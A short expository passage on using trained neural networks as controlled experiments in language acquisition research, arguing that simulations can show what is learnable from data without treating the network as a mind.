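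Trained networks also allow some experiments that nobody could do with people. A psychologist can't control everything a child sees and hears for years, but can train two copies of a network on different data and compare what they learn. If one copy learns a rule of grammar from ordinary speech alone, a learner doesn't need to be born with that rule to acquire it, though children might still learn it in another way. Van Rooij and colleagues accept this kind of conclusion from simulations because it is about what is possible, and it doesn't require mistaking the network for a mind.
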